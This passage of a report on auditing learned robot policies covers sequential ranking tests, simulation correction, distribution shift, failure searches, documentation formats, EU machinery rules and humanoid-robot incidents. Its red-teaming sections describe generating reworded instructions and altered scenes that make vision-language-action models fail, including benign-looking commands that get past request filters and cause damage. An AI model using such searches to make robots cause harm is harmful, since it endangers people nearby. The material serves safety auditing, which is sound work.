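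AnyRank was also compared with the method behind the leaderboard of RoboArena, a crowd-sourced benchmark in which people test robot policies in their own surroundings and state which of two they prefer. With 1,200 trials of four policies, the leaderboard method placed a policy called PG-Diff above π0-FAST. AnyRank did not rank that pair at that point, but with all the available data it ranked π0-FAST higher with 90% confidence. With seven policies, the leaderboard method's order changed between 2,450 and 5,106 trials, while AnyRank still could not separate the top five. The results may differ partly because people's preferences need not follow the average progress score that AnyRank uses. But a complete ranking of policies whose average scores run from 0.40 to 0.46 suggests far more certainty than the data support.

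Statistical tests cannot correct for a biased scorer, so people who award partial credit or state a preference should not know which policy they are watching. This is called blinding.

### Correcting simulated trials with real ones

Simulated trials are cheap, but a simulator gets friction, lighting and contact slightly wrong. Badithela and colleagues' 2025 method, SureSim, uses a small number of real trials to measure this error. The evaluator runs some trials both on the robot and in simulation, under matching conditions, and runs many more in simulation only. The estimate is the average simulated score plus the average difference between the real and simulated scores in the matched pairs:

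estimate = mean(simulated) + mean(real − simulated)

For example, if the robot scores 0.80 on average across all simulated trials, but real scores average 0.15 lower than simulated ones in the matched pairs, the estimate of its real average score is 0.65. More simulated trials reduce the uncertainty in the 0.80 average, but only more real trials reduce the uncertainty in the 0.15 correction.

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a policy that had learned only to pick up a tomato and put it on a plate. They had about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, with a 3D model of each, and a real robot attempted each object from five positions. With 60 matched objects and no extra simulation, the 90% interval for the average score was 0.187 wide. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed it to 0.16. Based on the savings the team reports, reaching the same precision with real trials alone would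 have taken over 25% more effort than SureSim required.

The benefit depends on whether simulated results track real ones. For a version of π0 adapted to several objects, the correlation was 0.59 when the tests covered four starting positions, and SureSim saved over 20% of the real trials. With one difficult position left out, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the savings disappeared. The simulator reproduced the difference between hard and easy positions, but not the smaller differences among the easy ones.

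The method helps little with harms that the simulator leaves out. If simulated water never spills, the simulated spill rate is always zero, and the whole estimate has to come from the correction. Sixty real trials without a spill would then show only that spills occur in less than about 5% of trials, the same as they would without any simulation.

AnyRank uses simulation more cautiously, to choose which policies to compare first. A misleading simulator can then waste trials but can't push the error rate above its limit. The gain is correspondingly modest. In a towel-folding comparison, using a simulator that predicted real performance well reduced the number of trials from 204 to 195.

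### When test conditions differ from conditions of use

All these methods, from the binomial interval to AnyRank, assume that the trials are independent random draws from the conditions in which the robot will work. Their guarantees do not extend to other conditions, and testing in a wide variety of scenes does not remove the need to know how often each scene occurs in use.

In another test for STEP, Snyder and colleagues had a robot clean up a spill. It succeeded in 80% of 50 trials with a white towel and a short blue mug, as in its training, but in only 28% with a checkered towel and a tall cyan mug. An audit with the familiar objects would have given a 95% interval of 66% to 90%, far above the success rate in a kitchen with the other set. Running 500 trials with the same success rate would narrow the interval to 76% to 83%, making the auditor more confident in an estimate that is wrong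 for that kitchen.

A sequential test can compare one policy under two sets of conditions as easily as two policies under the same conditions, so it can help reveal such a gap if testers think to change the relevant conditions. STEP needed at most 13 trials in each condition to detect the effect of the new towel and mug.

The independence requirement is just as easy to violate. Suppose an auditor runs 300 clean trials, 30 in each of ten kitchens. If failures occur at random, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. But if some kitchens have a layout or lighting that always makes the robot fail, the auditor has sampled only ten kitchens, and by the exact formula up to 26% of all kitchens could still be ones where it fails. Another 300 trials in the same ten kitchens wouldn't lower that figure, but one clean trial in each of 300 kitchens would lower it to about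 1%.

Sampling scenarios by computer solves the problem only inside the simulator. Curcio and colleagues took policies that had passed verification for a small range of starting conditions and tested them further. One did not stabilise the pole on the cart. Neither of the two early drone policies completed its course in a second, more realistic simulator, and one crashed. The 1% bound had been valid for the scenarios in the original simulation. Policies verified over a much wider range did better, and those trained with added sensor and control noise were the steadiest on the physical machines, even with a powerful fan blowing at them. These results support testing under broader conditions than those expected in use, though two relatively simple machines provide only limited evidence about household robots.

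An auditor can make the assumption less damaging by reporting a separate rate for each condition. Users can then weight the rates by how often they expect to meet each one:

overall rate = share of condition A × rate in A + share of condition B × rate in B

If one spill in five involves the unfamiliar towel and mug, the cleaning robot's success rate is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.28, or about 0.70. In a home that has only the unfamiliar set, it is 0.28. Each rate needs enough trials of its own, and the calculation omits any condition that nobody tested. Auditors can look for untested conditions by searching for situations in which the robot fails, but the share of failures they find is not the failure rate in use, because they concentrate on the situations most likely to cause failure.

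## Searching for failures before release

An auditor who can run a few thousand simulations can choose them at random to estimate how often the robot fails. The auditor can also use the results of earlier runs to choose each new one, trying to make the robot fail. This second approach can find failures that a random sample of the same size would probably miss. To use it, the auditor has to decide what the search may vary, such as the wording of an instruction or the position of the camera, and how to score runs so that the search can move towards worse ones.

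### Rewording the instruction

Morgan and colleagues found that ordinary rewordings lowered π0.5's success by about a fifth. Embodied red teaming looks for rewordings that do more damage. In *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (2024), Karnik, Hong and colleagues define the aim as choosing instructions c₁ to c_N that minimise

R(π, c₁) + … + R(π, c_N) − Div(c₁, …, c_N)

R is the success rate of the policy π on an instruction, and Div measures how much the instructions differ. Without Div, the search could return ten near-copies of one instruction that makes the policy fail. Each instruction must also be feasible, meaning the robot has learned the task and the scene allows it.

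The search program first gives a vision-language model a picture of the scene and a short task name, and asks for a set of challenging instructions. The model writes five sets, and the program keeps the most varied one. The robot attempts these instructions in simulation, and the program includes the ones the robot fails as examples in its next request. The search produces a list of instructions with a success rate for each.

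On one benchmark, a policy called 3D-Diffuser succeeded in 90% of trials with the original instructions but only 53% with the generated ones. On a second benchmark, its success rate fell from 79% to 3%. OpenVLA is a much larger model, and its success rate at picking up a Coke can fell from 76% to 31%. Part of the drop may come from bad instructions. One of the lowest-scoring examples, for a task named "push into drawer", only tells the robot to find the drawer and open it fully, so a robot that did exactly that would still be counted as failing.

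Karnik and colleagues also recorded a robot knocking objects off the table after harmless instructions, including one to rotate a blue object by ten degrees and keep it in place. A filter that blocks dangerous requests would let these instructions through. People who want a robot to do damage could look for them too.

Later work made the searches stronger and the instructions more natural. Tong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming*, used reinforcement learning to train a generator of varied instructions, which cut the average success rate from 93.33% to 5.85%. With a rate this low, the instructions may be ones that nobody would give a robot. Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation*, addressed this problem by searching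 within eight styles, such as slang or step-by-step instructions. For each style, their method, Q-DIG, keeps the instruction with the highest value of p(1 − p), where p is the robot's success rate. This value peaks at 0.25 when the robot succeeds half the time and is 0 when it always fails. Q-DIG gives no credit for constant failure because an instruction that never works may be unrealistic.

On one benchmark, Q-DIG covered 97% of the eight styles it aims for, against 33% for embodied red teaming. Much of the gap arises because embodied red teaming doesn't aim for those styles. Better evidence comes from a study in which 40 people ranked three instructions by how human they sounded. Q-DIG's instructions ranked best, with an average of 1.67, compared with 2.10 for plain rephrasing and 2.24 for embodied red teaming, although a separate rating found no significant advantage over rephrasing.

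Srikanth and colleagues also tried four of the instructions on a real arm. The robot pushed the can in 4, 7, 4 and 10 of ten attempts in simulation, and in 0, 8, 5 and 10 of ten on the real arm. They then attached generated instructions to existing demonstrations and retrained the policy, which raised the real arm's result on the first instruction from 0 to 7. In simulation, the same method raised one model's success on unseen Q-DIG instructions from 63.9% to 88.9%, but lowered its success on the original instructions from 97.4% to 93.8%.

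### Changing the scene

In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep the instruction fixed and search over 25 numbers that describe the scene, including the positions of the objects, the camera and the lamp. An evolutionary algorithm proposes eight scenes at a time, and a program repairs any that no longer match the instruction. The policy attempts each scene four times. The algorithm favours scenes that cause more failures, or that produce internal activations in the policy unlike those from earlier scenes.

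They compared this with two simpler searches, each also limited to 3,200 runs. One varied the scene randomly around its default, and the other looked for failures without trying to make them varied. The table gives each policy's success rate on scenes from the searches that were set aside for evaluation.

| Scenes | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 96.8% | 96.2% | 98.4% |
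| From random changes | 29.2% | 56.3% | 77.4% |
| From search for failures only | 27.9% | 45.8% | 55.0% |
| From search for failures and variety | 54.8% | 47.2% | 38.0% |

In the lower three rows, each policy faced only scenes in which it had already failed at least once, so these rates should not be expected in use. π0.5 looks the most robust of the three on the random scenes and the least robust on the varied ones, so the figures depend heavily on the search.

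The number of scenes a search finds can also mislead. Zhao and colleagues kept only scenes in which the policy sometimes succeeded, because they wanted successful runs for retraining. When they spread the changes evenly over the whole permitted range, the search found an average of 179 such scenes for π0.5 and none for π0-FAST, which failed too consistently. From these counts alone, a reader might conclude that π0-FAST was the safest policy. An audit should keep the scenes in which the robot always fails, since they matter most to a user.

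Retraining π0.5 on its own successful runs raised its success rate on the varied scenes from 38.0% to 81.8%, but lowered it on the default scenes to 95.6%. The same approach extends to other features of a scene. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), for example, describes a search over small changes to object shapes.

### Looking for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. Probability matters because a search that may change anything will always find a failure, for example by switching off the lights. As Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer explain in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the auditor supplies a simulator, a definition of the failure and a probability for everything the surroundings might do. A reinforcement-learning program then controls the surroundings. It receives a large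 penalty if the run ends without a failure, and a penalty at each step that is higher for less likely events.

In one of the paper's examples, a car approaches a crossing at 11.2 metres per second while a pedestrian steps onto the road. The program controls the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors. Suppose two sequences of three events both lead to a collision. The events have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 in the first sequence, and 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 in the second. If the penalty for each event is the negative logarithm of its probability, the penalties add up to 2.3 for the first sequence and 4.8 for the second. The program ranks the first higher because it is more likely, with a probability of 0.1 compared with 0.008.

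*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that the method found several kinds of near mid-air collision in simulations of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of other aircraft, and that the results contributed to the system's certification.

Koren and colleagues point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the probability of every other failure. This limit applies to single sequences, so the total risk can be much higher. If the most likely collision has a probability of one in a million, but 10,000 different sequences are about as likely, the total risk is about 1%. The limit also holds only if the program has found the most likely failure, and Koren and colleagues concede that it can get stuck on a less likely one. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), a newer learning algorithm found likelier failures than an older one, so an auditor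 who had used only the older one would have thought the car safer than it was.

When a robot works among people, the hardest input to supply is the probability of each human action. *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) avoids using these probabilities by counting errors instead. In its example, a worker brings parts to a robot arm and a driverless vehicle takes them away. The worker takes six steps, each chosen from four possible actions, which gives 4,096 sequences. With five settings each for the worker's walking speed and the two coordinates where they put the part down, there are 512,000 possible behaviours.

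Their program first removes impossible sequences, such as putting down a part that the worker never picked up. If too many remain, it gives priority to those that differ from the correct procedure by the fewest errors, such as a skipped step or two steps in the wrong order. It then adjusts the worker's movements to raise a risk score:

- 0 if the robot moves more slowly than a set threshold, typically 250 millimetres per second;
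- e^(−d) if it moves faster than that at a distance of d metres from the worker;
- 1 + F/F_max if it moves faster than that and touches the worker with force F, where F_max is the limit for that part of the body.

A fast-moving robot half a metre away scores 0.61, and a contact at half the permitted force scores 1.5. Huck and colleagues assume that the robot always reacts the same way to the same behaviour. This assumption suits programmed machines, but with a learned policy, an auditor would have to simulate each behaviour several times.

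### Mapping the boundary between success and failure

*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) maps the conditions under which a robot goes from mostly succeeding to mostly failing, because finding single failures does not show how far a user must stay from them. The map covers a scripted pick-and-place program, not a learned policy, but the procedure would work for either because it uses only the outcome of each run.

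The first stage spreads 20,000 simulated runs evenly over ranges of conditions such as friction, the object's mass and the number of obstacles. Half of the runs used a Franka arm with a two-fingered gripper, which succeeded 33.3% of the time, and half used a UR5e arm with a suction gripper, which succeeded 74.3% of the time. The second stage divides the ranges of five of the Franka's conditions into ten bins each and selects the bins with success rates between 30% and 70%. It then adds 10,000 runs within those bins, because a run whose outcome is almost certain provides little information. The Franka succeeded in 63.9% of these. All 30,000 runs took less than 14 hours on one workstation.

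Kim then fits a logistic model, which turns the conditions into a probability p of success. For friction μ and mass m in kilograms, it is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −1.469 + 3.691μ − 0.419m − 1.400μm

At the boundary, where p is one half, an object of 100 grams needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.43, and an object of one kilogram needs 0.82. Kim's text gives 0.62 for the heavier object, which does not follow from the formula. A fuller model with eight conditions assigns a failed run a higher risk than a successful one in 78.0% of random pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 75.4% with the first stage alone, and it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the placement of the new runs and how much from their number.

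To pass ROBOGATE, a policy must meet five criteria at once:

| Measure | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Successful runs | At least 92% |
| Collisions | None |
| Dropped objects | At most 3% of runs |
| Average time per run | At most 1.1 times the reference |
| Missed grasps | At most 1.2 times the reference |

Kim tested seven learned policies in a suite of 68 scenarios, and all seven failed every one. One was a version of GR00T N1.6 that had succeeded in 97.65% of trials on LIBERO, a benchmark that runs in a different simulator. The GR00T policy had no collisions in its 68 runs, but by the rule for clean records, its collision rate could still be as high as 4.3%.

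Kim attributes the fall from 97.65% to zero to differences in graphics, physics and objects between the simulators. The scenes and camera positions also differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the fall was due to the simulator itself. Seven models had no successes even in the easiest scenarios, which could also mean that the test passed images or commands incorrectly between the simulator and the models. Kim rules this out because the scripted program succeeded in all 68 scenarios, but such a program can usually get the objects' positions directly from the simulator, in which case a bad camera image would not affect it. Whatever the cause, a high score in one simulator did not predict success in the other.

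### Checking recorded runs against written rules

A pass-or-fail result does little to guide a search for failures, because a near-collision with a person counts the same as a run in which the robot kept well away. Signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about behaviour over time, provides a score for how well a recorded run obeys those rules.

Take the rule "always stay more than 0.5 metres from a person". Its score is the smallest value of the distance minus 0.5 over the whole run:

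score = min over t of (d(t) − 0.5)

If the robot must stay at least 0.50 metres from a person and its distance at five moments is 1.40, 0.90, 0.62, 0.45 and 0.80 metres, the differences from the limit are 0.90, 0.40, 0.12, −0.05 and 0.30. The score is the smallest difference, −0.05, so the robot broke the rule by five centimetres, even though its average distance was 0.83 metres.

The notation can also express deadlines. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) tests a small wheeled robot against the rule that if it comes within 0.5 metres of an obstacle, it must move away within 50 time steps. That rule would be far too lenient if the obstacle were a person, because the robot could hit them and still obey the rule by backing off in time.

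In their procedure, a regulator writes the rules and scores 100 recorded runs, without any access to the policy's weights. The designer then changes the reward and retrains the policy, and the regulator scores it again. For a simulated racing car that had to return to the track within 60 time steps of leaving it, the results were:

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that obeyed the rule | 8% | 99% |
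| Average score | −17.4 | 0.8 |
| Worst score | −19 | −19 |

The one remaining violation was as bad as any before, although the average made the problem look solved. The share of runs that obeyed a rule against accelerating in sharp turns rose from 87% to 95%, but the average violation of that rule became more severe.

The same is true of the distance rule. If a robot stays 0.9 metres away from people in 99 runs and touches someone in the hundredth, its average score is 0.39 and its worst is −0.5. An auditor concerned with injuries needs the worst score and the number of runs, since a robot's worst score can look better simply because fewer runs were recorded. *HARP-Bench* (2026), a simulated test of robot arms around people, reports the smallest distance in each run but then averages it over the runs, which can also hide a contact. It avoids this problem by also reporting the share of runs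 with a collision.

A regulator can apply the rules only to recorded runs, and Sakano and colleagues leave the choice of those runs to others. A search could supply them by changing the scene to lower the score a rule gives the run.

### Contact and people in simulation

Most of these searches take place in simulation, because thousands of deliberate failures would wreck real robots and endanger the people near them. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) surveys the differences between simulated and real behaviour, and ways to reduce them. Some evidence suggests that simulators can predict real performance well. In *H2RBench* (2026), success rates in simulation and on a real robot correlated at 0.97 across four tasks and four training methods, or 0.89 when the training included demonstrations by people. But if a simulator overstated every success rate by 20 percentage points, its results would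 still correlate perfectly with the real ones, and these figures measure how often robots finished tasks rather than how often they caused harm.

Simulated contact is often crude. *HRIBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that work with people, approximates touch from labels on the hands and the distance to objects, and warns against its use as a real-world safety evaluation. Such a model can detect that a robot has reached someone's hand, but it is a poor basis for judging whether the contact would hurt.

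Simulated people are a bigger problem. In *HARP-Bench*, they follow a script and do not adapt to the robot. *Ratatouille* (2025), a study of robots that navigate among pedestrians, represents distracted or provocative people by shrinking the safety margin they keep, and acknowledges that real people move differently. Recordings of real pedestrians only partly solve the problem. According to *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025), people change how they move when a robot is near, and the change depends on the robot's body and behaviour. Data collected around one robot may therefore be wrong for another.

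Simulator errors can make a search report failures that could not really happen, or miss real ones that the simulator cannot produce. The auditor can identify a false report by recreating the scene with a real robot and a dummy. Missed failures are harder to correct because the search gives no hint of where to look.

### Clean results and conditions of use

A search that finds no failures may simply have been too weak. Srikanth and colleagues had to double the number of rounds for π0.5, from six to twelve, because it was harder to make fail than the other models. An auditor limited to six rounds might have given it a more favourable report. When a search finds no failures, the report should therefore state what the search could vary and how many runs it made. The auditor can also test the search itself on known failures. *StressDream* (2026) reports such a test of a method that steers an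 AI video model towards bad outcomes of a robot's planned movements. The test measured how many recorded failures the method predicted, and how often it predicted failure for runs that had gone well. Many of those successful runs looked risky on inspection, so the predictions were not all false alarms.

Searching for failures can inform a decision about release, even though it yields neither a failure rate nor proof that the robot is safe. When the cause of a failure is known, avoiding that cause can become a condition of use. If the cup robot spills when its camera has moved, the operator can fix the camera in place and stop the robot if the camera shifts. This helps even if nobody knows how often cameras move. Kim proposes limits of this kind for the Franka arm, including a friction coefficient above 0.49 and a mass below 0.94 kilograms. At the friction limit, however, the arm still fails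 half the time, so a usable condition would have to be much stricter.

This works less well when the failures have no visible pattern. OpenVLA picked up the can when told to approach the table, locate the can and lift it carefully, but failed when told to approach the table, extend the arm and gently lift the can. Karnik and colleagues could not find a rule that separated the instructions that worked from those that didn't, and a user is no more likely to find one. The manufacturer could still limit the robot to a fixed menu of tested commands, but users would then be unable to give instructions in their own words, which is a large part of such a model's appeal.

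## Documentation for users and its limits

A manufacturer may know that its robot spills when the camera has moved, but the person who dusts the camera usually doesn't. Documentation is supposed to inform that person. Some of the formats engineers have developed describe the conditions a robot needs, while others describe its test results or the rules it has to follow.

### Tables and cards

A capability analysis table lists the conditions that must hold before a robot does what people expect. Edwards, McGuire and Redfield (2020), in *Establishing Reliable Robot Behavior using Capability Analysis Tables*, explain how to build one for a robot that somebody else designed, and use an early Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example. The person writing the table starts by naming the robot's core behaviours, which for the Roomba are driving, cleaning and charging. The expected results become rows, the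 inputs become columns, and each cell holds the condition that the input has to meet. In simplified form:

| Expected result | Battery level | Warning light | Type of cleaning | Velocity | Previous state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels move | Has a value | Off | | Available | Charging |
| Robot picks up dirt | Has a value | Off | Available | | Charging |
| Power level rises | Has a value | | | None | Cleaning |

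A blank cell means that the input doesn't matter for that result. All the other conditions in a row must hold together, so the first row amounts to a logical statement:

battery has a value ∧ warning light off ∧ velocity available ∧ previously charging ⟹ wheels move

If several sets of conditions can produce the same result, each set gets its own sub-row. Making the table requires only a spreadsheet, and Edwards and colleagues intend it for people who are not experts on the robot. When something goes wrong, the user can check the row for the condition that failed.

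For a learned policy, meeting the listed conditions no longer guarantees success. π0 completed the cup task in about two thirds of trials with its camera in the original position, so the robot could meet every listed condition and still fail about a third of the time. The table would need a success rate beside each set of conditions. Bharadhwaj's specification sheet, by contrast, gives scores but omits the conditions that produced them.

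Model cards come closer to combining the two. A model card describes a trained model's intended use, test data, performance and known limitations (Mavračić, *Policy Cards*, 2025). Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) and wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people, instruments and environments. For a robot, that could mean separate success rates for each camera position and for dim light. Developers often leave out the parts that matter most for safety. Liang, Rajani and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards on the sharing platform Hugging Face for *What's documented in AI?* (2024) and found that developers filled in the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often.

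Mavračić objects that model cards only describe. They don't specify what a system may do in a particular place, and software cannot enforce them. A policy card is a structured file of rules that people and programs can both use. Each rule names a subject, an action, a resource, a condition and an effect, and the effect must be to allow the action, deny it or refer it to a person. For the cup robot, one rule might be:

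- subject: the kitchen robot
- action: carry
- resource: an open cup
- condition: the route passes above electronics
- effect: deny

The card also specifies which events the system must log, how long the operator keeps the logs, and which measurements count as an automatic failure. Anyone who grants an exception has to give a reason and an expiry time. A checking program rejects cards with missing sections or contradictory dates. It doesn't test whether the robot recognises an open cup, however, so a valid card may contain a rule the robot can't follow. Mavračić's worked examples cover finance, healthcare and defence, but not household robots.

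| Format | Main content | Measured failure rates | Can it stop the robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability analysis table | Conditions for each behaviour | No | No |
| Model card | Intended use, test results, limitations | Sometimes | No |
| Policy card | Permitted and forbidden actions, logging, thresholds | No, only limits on them | Yes, if other software enforces it |

### Documents for robots and models in use

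The documents that accompany products are much less precise than these formats allow. A notice on the sales page for Unitree's G1, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall and weighing around 35 kilograms, tells users to keep a sufficient safe distance but does not give one in metres. It also advises private buyers to understand the limitations of humanoid robots before ordering, but does not list those limitations.

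iRobot's manuals for the Roomba are more useful because they name particular hazards and tell the owner what to do about them. The owner should pick up power cords before cleaning, since the robot may drag one along and pull an object off a table. If a room opens onto a balcony, the owner should put a barrier in front of it. The manuals also ask for supervision of children and pets. They contain no failure rates, but an owner who has picked up the cord doesn't need to know how often the robot would have caught on it. Such advice is possible because a vacuum cleaner does one job and its makers have decades of experience with what goes wrong.

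The developer card for OpenVLA, one of the models whose instructions Karnik and colleagues reworded, warns that the model will not work on robots or setups missing from its training data without further training. Physical Intelligence's notes on its public release of π0 similarly warn developers that the model "may or may not work for you". The OpenVLA card gives no success rates and does not mention people, so it contains no safe distance, advice about children or list of tasks to avoid.

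A company that builds a product on such a model has to test the complete robot and write down what it found, rather than simply pass these documents on to its customers. For the cup robot, a useful entry might read: "In 200 deliveries across 20 kitchens, the robot spilled six times, four of them after its camera had moved. Close the lid, and check the camera mark before each use." The numbers are invented. The entry is useful because it includes the number of spills, a condition under which most of them happened, and steps the user can take.

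### Intended use and foreseeable misuse

Annex III to the European Union's machinery regulation defines intended use as use in accordance with the information in the instructions, so the manufacturer decides what counts as intended use when it writes them. If the instructions limit the cup robot to closed cups, carrying an open one is outside its intended use.

Instructions don't end the manufacturer's responsibility. The same annex defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that the instructions do not intend but that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The manufacturer must consider such misuse in the risk assessment, the design and the instructions. If an abnormal use would create a risk, the design has to prevent that use. People will predictably hand a kitchen robot an open cup, so forbidding it in the manual would not be enough. The manufacturer might add a gripper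 that fits only the lidded cup, or software that prevents the robot from lifting anything else.

A manufacturer's duty to account for predictable misuse is much wider when a robot accepts spoken instructions. People can misuse a drill in a limited number of ways, and manufacturers have learned most of them over a century. Owners of a robot that responds to ordinary language will ask it to carry hot soup, hold the baby's bottle or fetch a knife, even if those tasks are not on its list of tested tasks. Shortening the list narrows the intended use, but it also means that more of the requests people predictably make count as misuse. The manufacturer therefore gains little by shortening the list unless the robot declines requests outside it.

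The law also requires control systems to prevent reasonably foreseeable human errors from leading to hazardous situations. The operator must be able to check from the controls that nobody is in the danger zone, or the machine must be unable to start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning signal and leave people time to get away.

The instructions must cover the intended use, known kinds of misuse, residual risks, protective measures the user should take and, if necessary, how to train operators. If non-professionals will use the product, the wording must suit their likely level of education. Sales literature may not contradict the instructions on health and safety.

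The required contents do not include a failure rate. Under residual risk, a manufacturer could warn that the robot may drop things but not say how often it did so in tests. The regulation is much stricter about noise. If the sound level at the workstation exceeds 70 decibels, the instructions must give the level, the measurement uncertainty and the measurement conditions. For handheld machines, they must also give the measured vibration and its uncertainty. Robot makers could report spills and collisions in the same way, with the number of trials and an interval for the true rate.

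### Reading, understanding and obeying

Some people drop out at each step between a printed warning and safer behaviour. Suppose 40% of owners read the page about open cups, half of those remember it when they are making tea, and half of those bother to find a lid. The warning then changes the behaviour of 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%, of owners. Doubling the number of readers would raise this only to 20%.

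Users may not read the documentation. For *Life Is Too Short to RTFM*, Blackler, Gomez and colleagues (2016) gave questionnaires about everyday domestic and personal products to 170 people over seven years, and followed 15 others through diaries and interviews. Most people did not read the manuals. Younger people were less likely to use them than middle-aged and older people, as were more educated people compared with less educated people. These findings rest on people's own accounts of how they used ordinary products, and they may well give a walking robot more attention.

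Experiments on terms of service measure reading directly. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 people to join a fictitious social network. Participants spent an average of 51 seconds on terms that would have taken about 15 minutes to read. The terms required them to hand over their first-born child as payment, but 93% agreed to them and 98% missed that clause. Joining a website carries no obvious physical danger, so the result doesn't transfer directly to robot manuals. It is more relevant to safety conditions that a robot company puts in the terms customers accept in an app.

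Warnings have some effect once people notice them. Cox, Wogalter and colleagues (1997) pooled experiments that compared behaviour with and without a warning in *Do Product Warnings Increase Safe Behavior?*, and concluded that warnings make people behave more safely. How much they help depends on how much effort it takes to comply. In *Effects of Cost and Social Influence on Warning Compliance* (1989), Wogalter, Allison and McKenna had students carry out a chemistry task with instructions to wear protective equipment. Students complied more often when the equipment was close at hand. They also tended to copy another person in the room, who was secretly working for the experimenters. By the same logic, a rule about lids should work better if the lids are next to the cups, and a spectator will probably judge the safe distance from a robot by where everyone else is standing.

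Users can also misread numbers. For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what that forecast means. It means that rain falls on three out of ten days with similar conditions. New York was the only city where a majority chose this answer. In the European cities, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the day, and the second was that it would rain over 30% of the area.

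These people had seen weather forecasts all their lives, and a robot's score is far less familiar. A score of 0.87 on Bharadhwaj's sheet means that the auditors accepted 87% of the stretches of time they watched. A buyer could take it to mean that 87% of deliveries succeed, that the robot finishes 87% of each delivery, or that 87% of customers are satisfied. Gigerenzer and colleagues trace the confusion to forecasts that leave out what the percentage refers to. A count such as "six spills in 200 deliveries" includes this information, though the buyer still wouldn't know whether the robot spilled cold water or hot tea.

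Even people who have seen a robot fail may keep trusting it. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide people to a meeting room. Smoke then filled the corridor and an alarm went off. The robot pointed to an unfamiliar exit instead of the door the participants had come in by. All 26 followed it, although half of them had watched it guide them badly a few minutes earlier. Because that half was only 13 people, the rule for clean records allows that as many as one in five people might still refuse to follow after seeing such a failure. But if first-hand experience of a robot's mistakes has so little effect, a note about its limitations deep in the manual is unlikely to have more.

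A product's name can also influence users more than its manual does. Teoh (2020) surveyed about 2,000 American drivers for *What's in a Name?*, and 48% thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel when using a system called Autopilot. No more than a third thought so for any of four other driver-assistance systems with comparable abilities. Respondents were given only the systems' names, not Tesla's instructions, which told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Similarly, marketing a robot as a helper for the whole house could lead users to believe it has been tested on more tasks than it has.

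### People who never see the document

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a boy in the abdomen during a martial-arts show at an amusement park in Urumqi, China. In footage shared by NBC News, children and adults stand around the robot as it throws a few punches, turns in a circle and raises its leg. The boy doubles over, and the robot takes a few steps back (Johnson, 2026, *You have to see this! Child kicked by robot at amusement park*). Chinese state media reported that he was not seriously hurt and that the park paused the performance. His parents went to the police, according to TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026).

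The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* identifies the robot only as a likely Unitree G1 and notes that nobody has established exactly why it kicked the boy. The parents said that staff were controlling the robot, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) by RT en Español, a Russian state outlet. If so, the kick may have been an operator's mistake or part of a routine that the robot performed correctly with a child in the way. The case is therefore not evidence that a learned policy malfunctioned.

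The park incident is better evidence about documentation, because the child was a bystander who had no reason to have seen the robot's manual. *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), an article in China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊), reports that the park had no solid barrier and that many children were watching from close by. A fence would have kept the child out of reach of the kick, whether a person, a program or a learned policy had caused it.

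More is known about an earlier accident, on 12 November 2025, when a robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a kindergarten visit to the science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei. She needed three stitches and lost four teeth, one immediately and three later. In 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026), a report from the Yangtse Evening Post's news service, a museum official says that the operator misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. The operator worked full-time for the company that ran the museum's robot shows. That company confirmed that Unitree had made the robot, and it settled with the family in August 2026, according to 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应：已与家属达成和解* (2026).

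An instruction to keep a sufficient distance leaves the user to judge what is sufficient, which is the judgement that went wrong in Xiangyang. According to the girl's mother, who watched the museum's surveillance recording, the robot took two steps forward before it spun round and kicked, while her daughter stood still. A safe distance therefore has to include how far the robot can travel before it kicks as well as the length of its leg. The operator of a show can only guess these distances, but a manufacturer can measure both and state the total in metres.

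The mother also pointed to a video from two months earlier in which the museum's director invited the public to dance with the robot. The European rule on sales literature would bar a manufacturer from making such an invitation if its instructions required people to keep their distance. It is less clear whether the rule would apply to a museum advertising its own show.

Bystanders like these children are becoming more common. China Newsweek cites an estimate that robot rentals in China would grow from about 1 billion yuan in 2025 to more than 10 billion in 2026, with robots appearing at shop openings and weddings. Renting also separates the buyer, who received the manual, from the people at the event. European law at least defines anyone in a danger zone as an exposed person, whether or not they operate the machine, and its requirements for guards and warning signals protect bystanders too.

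### One document for many homes and versions

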